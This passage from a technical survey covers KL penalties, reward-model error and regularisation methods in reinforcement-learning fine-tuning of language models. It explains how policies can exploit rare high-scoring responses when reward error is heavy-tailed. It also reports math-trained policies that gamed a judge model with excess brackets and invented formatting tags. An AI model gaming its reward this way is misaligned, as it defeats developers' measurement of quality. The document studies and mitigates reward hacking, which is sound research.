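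Most of the discarded tokens were ones the policy was already nearly certain of, such as mathematical symbols, while words like "wait" and "therefore" usually kept their gradients. Su and colleagues conclude that the rule removes noise and preserves exploration. The pattern also follows from measuring the change in entropy as a ratio. With two possible tokens, entropy rises by 82% if the probability of one falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, but it falls by only 3% if the probabilities move from 50–50 to 60–40. The rule therefore restricts updates more where the policy is nearly certain of the next token than where several tokens are about equally likely.

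A policy can change substantially while its entropy stays the same. If two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% swap probabilities, the entropy is unchanged, but the policy now favours the other token. Entropy ratio clipping would allow this, so it has to be combined with a limit on how much the sampled tokens' probabilities change. Unlike PPO's clip, entropy ratio clipping also discards gradients that would undo an excessive change.

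## Reward errors and performance on unseen data

When developers train a policy with a learned reward model, they limit its movement mainly to keep it where the scores are reliable. Scores from verifiable rewards are mostly right, so there the limit needs another purpose, such as preventing collapse or preserving abilities that the training prompts don't exercise.

### Rare responses with very high scores

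A large enough scoring error can outweigh the KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that whether this happens depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score falls more slowly than any exponential as the score rises.

Suppose ordinary responses have an average reward of 0 and a class of faulty responses has a reward of $r$. If the policy gives the faulty class a total probability of $1/r$, the mean reward rises by about 1. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats, under two assumptions about how often the reference policy produces faulty responses.

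| Score $r$ | Reference probability $1/r^2$ (heavy tail) | Reference probability $e^{-r}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, the same false gain requires less KL divergence as the faulty responses' score rises. At β = 0.1 and a score of 1,000, the KL penalty is only 0.0006. With a light tail, the faulty responses become rare so quickly as the score rises that the required KL divergence approaches 1 nat.

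Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be barely better than the reference, because a small divergence then allows only a small change in mean quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

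They also prove that relaxing the penalty can be safe. If the error and the true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit.

The first theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them, because a policy has to sample a faulty response before it can learn to repeat it. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless think that holding the divergence at a target, as the controller of Ziegler and colleagues does, could have bad results. Once the mean reward is large, the policy can raise it further by making its rare faulty responses more extreme and letting the others get worse. Capping the reward of each response would rule out catastrophic Goodhart.

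Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were tested for heavy-tailed scores. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Samples of this size reveal little about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and a long training run may sample far more responses. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for text that the larger model scored highly. A policy that, 1% of the time, wrote the highest-scoring text they found would raise mean reward by 0.026 and KL divergence by 13.35 nats. At any β above about 0.002, the KL penalty would exceed the gain in reward.

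These tests suggest that two reward models have light-tailed errors, but newer models may differ. The encouraging theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

### Relaxing the penalty on hard prompts

Several methods from earlier sections weaken the KL penalty on hard prompts or low-scoring responses. Hong and colleagues do this only after an automatic check has marked the answer correct, so they run little risk of rewarding a wrong one. Zheng and colleagues use a learned reward model and reduce the KL coefficient from 0.05 to nearly zero on responses that score badly. Whether this is safe depends on how accurate the reward model is on those responses, which cannot be inferred from a low score.

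Dai and colleagues found that their reward models were less reliable on responses that the preference data didn't support. If hard prompts are also rare in the preference data, a weaker KL penalty on those prompts gives the policy more freedom where the reward scores may be least reliable.

Even the full coefficient gives limited protection. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of one response over another by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for each point by which the first scores higher. If the reference policy produces one faulty response for every 100 million ordinary ones, and the faulty one scores a point higher, the optimal policy would produce the faulty response nearly five times as often as the ordinary ones. In practice, the policy would probably never sample the faulty response during training, so at such coefficients the response's rarity and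 the limited length of training protect the policy more than the penalty does.

Before relaxing the KL penalty, a developer can check the risk by collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and measuring the reward model's accuracy on them, separately for easy and hard prompts. Reading the highest-scoring responses would also help, because a few extreme errors barely change the accuracy.

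### Rewards that only correlate with quality

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, protect against every true reward that has a given correlation with the measured one. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, and let $c$ be their correlation. (The paper calls it $r$.) The true reward $T$ then splits into a part that follows the measured reward $R$ and a part that does not:

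$$T=cR+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,N,$$

where $N$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $R$. The developer can measure $R$ but knows nothing else about $N$. If $N$ is as unfavourable as possible for the new policy π, its mean true reward is

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]^2},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1.$$

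The method trains the policy to maximise this lower bound. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ depends on the probability ratio itself instead of its log, so it penalises making rare responses common much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example with a score of 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.006 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1.

Suppose the measured reward in this example is the sum of true quality, with variance 1, and the error from the faulty responses, with variance about 1. The correlation $c$ is then 0.71. If the policy gives the faulty responses a probability of 0.1%, the rescaled reward rises by 0.71, and the bound is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × √(1 − 0.5) = 0. If the faulty responses have average quality, the true gain is also zero, so the objective correctly does not increase.

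Liu and colleagues tested the method on RLHF, using a 70-million-parameter model for the measured reward and an 8-billion-parameter model for the true reward. They compared it with an ensemble of reward models and with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier method that subtracts a multiple of the square root of $\chi^2$ from the measured reward. The table's first two columns show rewards on their original scales, and the last shows the lower bound at $c$ = 0.4.

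| Policy | True reward | Measured reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 15.97 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Reward model ensemble | 16.12 | −0.17 | – |
| ORPO | 16.51 | −0.23 | −1.84 |
| Max-min method | 16.32 | −0.21 | −0.10 |

The max-min method has a better worst case than ORPO, which is what it optimises, but ORPO's gain in true reward is about 50% larger. Some of ORPO's lead may come from tuning, since its coefficient was chosen using the true reward, which is unknown in a real application. The ensemble has the highest measured reward but the smallest gain in true reward.

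The extra caution helped in a pandemic-control simulation, where the max-min method ended with a higher true reward than the reference policy and ORPO ended with a lower one. But the max-min method can be sensitive to $c$. In a traffic simulation, it beat the reference policy at $c$ = 0.3 and 0.4 and did worse at the other seven values from 0.1 to 0.9. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating $c$ by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's outputs.

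### Looking for flat regions of the reward

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, rather than close to its starting point. They argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to a response greatly changes its score but hardly affects its quality.

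Such peaks must raise the reward model's loss. Let $P$ be the share of response pairs that are similar but have scores more than $K$ apart, and suppose that the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most $D$, which is less than $K$. Then

$$\text{excess Bradley-Terry loss}\ \ge\ 2\,\big[\sigma(K)-\sigma(D)\big]^2P.$$

With $K$ = 2 and $D$ = 0.2, the reward model predicts a preference of at least 88% where the true figure is at most 55%. If this happens on a tenth of pairs, the loss is at least 0.022 higher than it would be under the true reward.

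The training method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a multiple of $\|\nabla J\|^2$ from the objective, where $J$ is the mean measured reward. A large gradient means that a small change to the policy's parameters has a large effect on the reward, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. Calculating its gradient exactly would require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it. In terms of a loss to be minimised, they compute the gradient $g$, shift the parameters by $\varepsilon g$, compute a second gradient $g'$ on the same responses, and then update the original parameters with

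$$g+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g'-g).$$

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the two $g$ terms cancel, apart from the effects of gradient clipping. The update then uses only $g'$, the gradient at a slightly worse policy. In one set-up, the method lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

The theory linking flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. Rewards can also be wrong in a flat region. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers in general, a small edit won't change the score much, so gradient regularisation would not detect the error.

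### Fixed β, falling β and reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets. In theory, as shown earlier, $k$ rounds with resets are equivalent to one round with β/k, so lowering β should work as well as resetting.

The experiment used Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model providing both the preference labels and the final scores. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with β = 0.3 and regular resets reached about the same measured reward after 1,200 steps as one trained with a fixed β of 0.06. But the model trained with resets had a much higher gold reward, and none of the fixed β values tested matched it.

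Ackermann and colleagues also lowered β in steps, using β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on, while keeping the original reference. This did better than a fixed β but worse than resetting the reference. Since lowering β and resetting the reference have the same optimal policies in theory, the difference must come from the path that training takes. They suggest that a reset keeps the policy near a good region it has just found, whereas lowering β only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

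Measurements during training fit this explanation. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Resetting as soon as the reward stalled would have missed this later phase, so the resets came every 200 steps. Longer rounds worked better still but required more compute.

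The gold model preferred the Pythia-1B policy's summaries to those in the dataset 62.2% of the time with a fixed β and 78.1% of the time with resets. Resets also raised this rate for two of the three other models, but the two methods performed about equally on Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 82.5% and 82.0%.

### Results for gradient regularisation

For general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the preference data and to evaluate the results. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano rated each policy's responses above the dataset's.

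| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The process was run three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a new reward model trained each time. Gradient regularisation averaged 32.6%, resets 30.6% and the KL penalty 30.4%. Gradient regularisation did best with the two weaker reward models, and resets did best with the strongest.

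Gradient regularisation may not beat resets on every task. In single-run ablations on the Reddit task, Pythia-1B scored at most 58.4% with gradient regularisation. If this score is also a win rate against the dataset's summaries, it is lower than both earlier results for the same model, although training length may have differed.

The researchers compared two sources of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One was a rule that checked the final answer. The other was a small language model that was given the correct answer and judged the solution. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

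| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding excess brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented much of the damage in the larger model, but when the reward came from the rule, the penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 without tuning it for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have done better with the rule.

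The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder problems from the MATH dataset and divided the test questions into five groups by initial accuracy. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy without regularisation fell in every group except the easiest. On the hardest questions, it fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with gradient regularisation. Overall accuracy was 54.8% without regularisation and 57.6% with it. The experiment did not include a KL penalty.

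### Is the penalty needed for reasoning?

Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty when rewards are verifiable. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped it, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a very small coefficient of 0.001.

The main reasons for dropping the KL penalty are that an automatic check leaves less reward error for the policy to exploit and that the penalty discourages new solutions. The penalty also requires a second copy of the model in memory. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) adds that the penalty can itself destabilise training, because its gradient contains the factor $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+1$, which has no upper limit. If the policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference gives it one in a million,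 the factor is about 14. Multiplied by β = 0.001, this is negligible, but at β = 1 it is much larger than a typical GRPO advantage.

Melo and colleagues deliberately made training unstable by using five times the usual learning rate and one-twelfth the usual batch size. GRPO learned faster at first, but its accuracy then fell well below the original model's. Of the KL coefficients they tried, only β = 1.0 helped prevent this, and it lowered performance.

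The same model stayed stable without any KL penalty at the usual learning rate and batch size, so the size of the updates seems to matter more than the distance from the reference model. The researchers prevented the collapse by predicting how much each token would change the policy or the objective and discarding those whose predicted effect was too large. This removed fewer than 8% of tokens. On MATH, the method needed a thirtieth as many responses as GRPO with the usual settings.

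In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a slower failure by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but after about 140 steps, accuracy began to fall on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition used for validation. The reward was correct throughout, so the policy was learning methods that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones.

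When training resumed from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty towards that checkpoint, coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1.0 prevented it but also stopped further progress. A penalty towards the original model made performance deteriorate rapidly.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the direction of the divergence, because the usual penalty increases little when the policy abandons solution methods that the reference policy often uses. In their measurements, raising β sharply reduced the usual divergence but had much less effect on the divergence in the other direction, which grows when the policy abandons such methods.

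The proposed remedy, ARMOR, adds one correct response from the reference policy to every rollout set, so the policy keeps training on methods that already worked. It also replaces the policy in PPO's probability ratio with a mixture of the policy and the reference, which loosens the clipping limit on tokens that are more likely under the reference. For example, suppose a token has a probability of 1% under the policy and 20% under the reference. If the mixture is 80% policy and 20% reference, the token's probability under the policy can rise to 2.2% in one update, instead of the usual 1.2%.

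The added responses alone stopped the decline, and the mixture allowed further gains. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 40.6% at the best DAPO checkpoint to 45.8% after 200 more steps. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. The three included AIME 2024, which the researchers used to choose checkpoints, but accuracy also improved on the other two.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports a small experiment on GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The penalty measured divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, not from a frozen reference. A small network had to reverse sequences of seven tokens and received a reward only if the whole answer was correct. Averaged over 20 runs, the error rate was 14.5% with the penalty and 66.6% without it. Training took several gradient steps on each batch, so the penalty limited each update, much like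 PPO's clipping. The result may therefore not apply to penalties that use a frozen reference.

Kaddour also removed every rollout set in which all rewards were equal, and the error rate rose from 6.3% to 29.7% on sequences of eight tokens. The KL term stays active on these sets, and in this task it helped by pulling the policy back towards the one that generated the batch. DAPO removes such sets and still works well on large models, so the result may not hold more widely.

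### Forgetting and new kinds of data

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared the stages of RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning, especially when the inputs differed more from the training data, but its outputs were much less diverse. The comparison measures the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

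In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning also preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both reach similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. They argue that reinforcement learning naturally tends towards solutions with a low divergence.

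For example, suppose a prompt has two correct answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 9% and 1%. Among policies that always answer correctly, the one closest to the original gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, with a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy that learns from its own correct answers is trained on the two answers in roughly these proportions. Supervised examples might contain only the second answer, and a model that learned to give it every time would have a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

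These results link a small divergence to less forgetting, but they don't show that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning would reduce forgetting further. A penalty may help little if training stays close to the original model without one.

Tests outside mathematics give mixed results. With DAPO, ARMOR's extra training also raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 38.3% to 42.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 56.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. When Huang and colleagues combined ARMOR with another algorithm, the 7-billion-parameter model improved in mathematics, but its GPQA accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.0%.

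A KL penalty is an indirect way to preserve other abilities, because trainers usually calculate it only on the training prompts. A policy trained on mathematics could stay close to the reference on those prompts and still change its answers to medical questions. Ouyang and colleagues took a more direct approach with InstructGPT by also training the model, during reinforcement learning, to predict text from its original training data. This was meant to prevent its performance on standard language benchmarks from falling.
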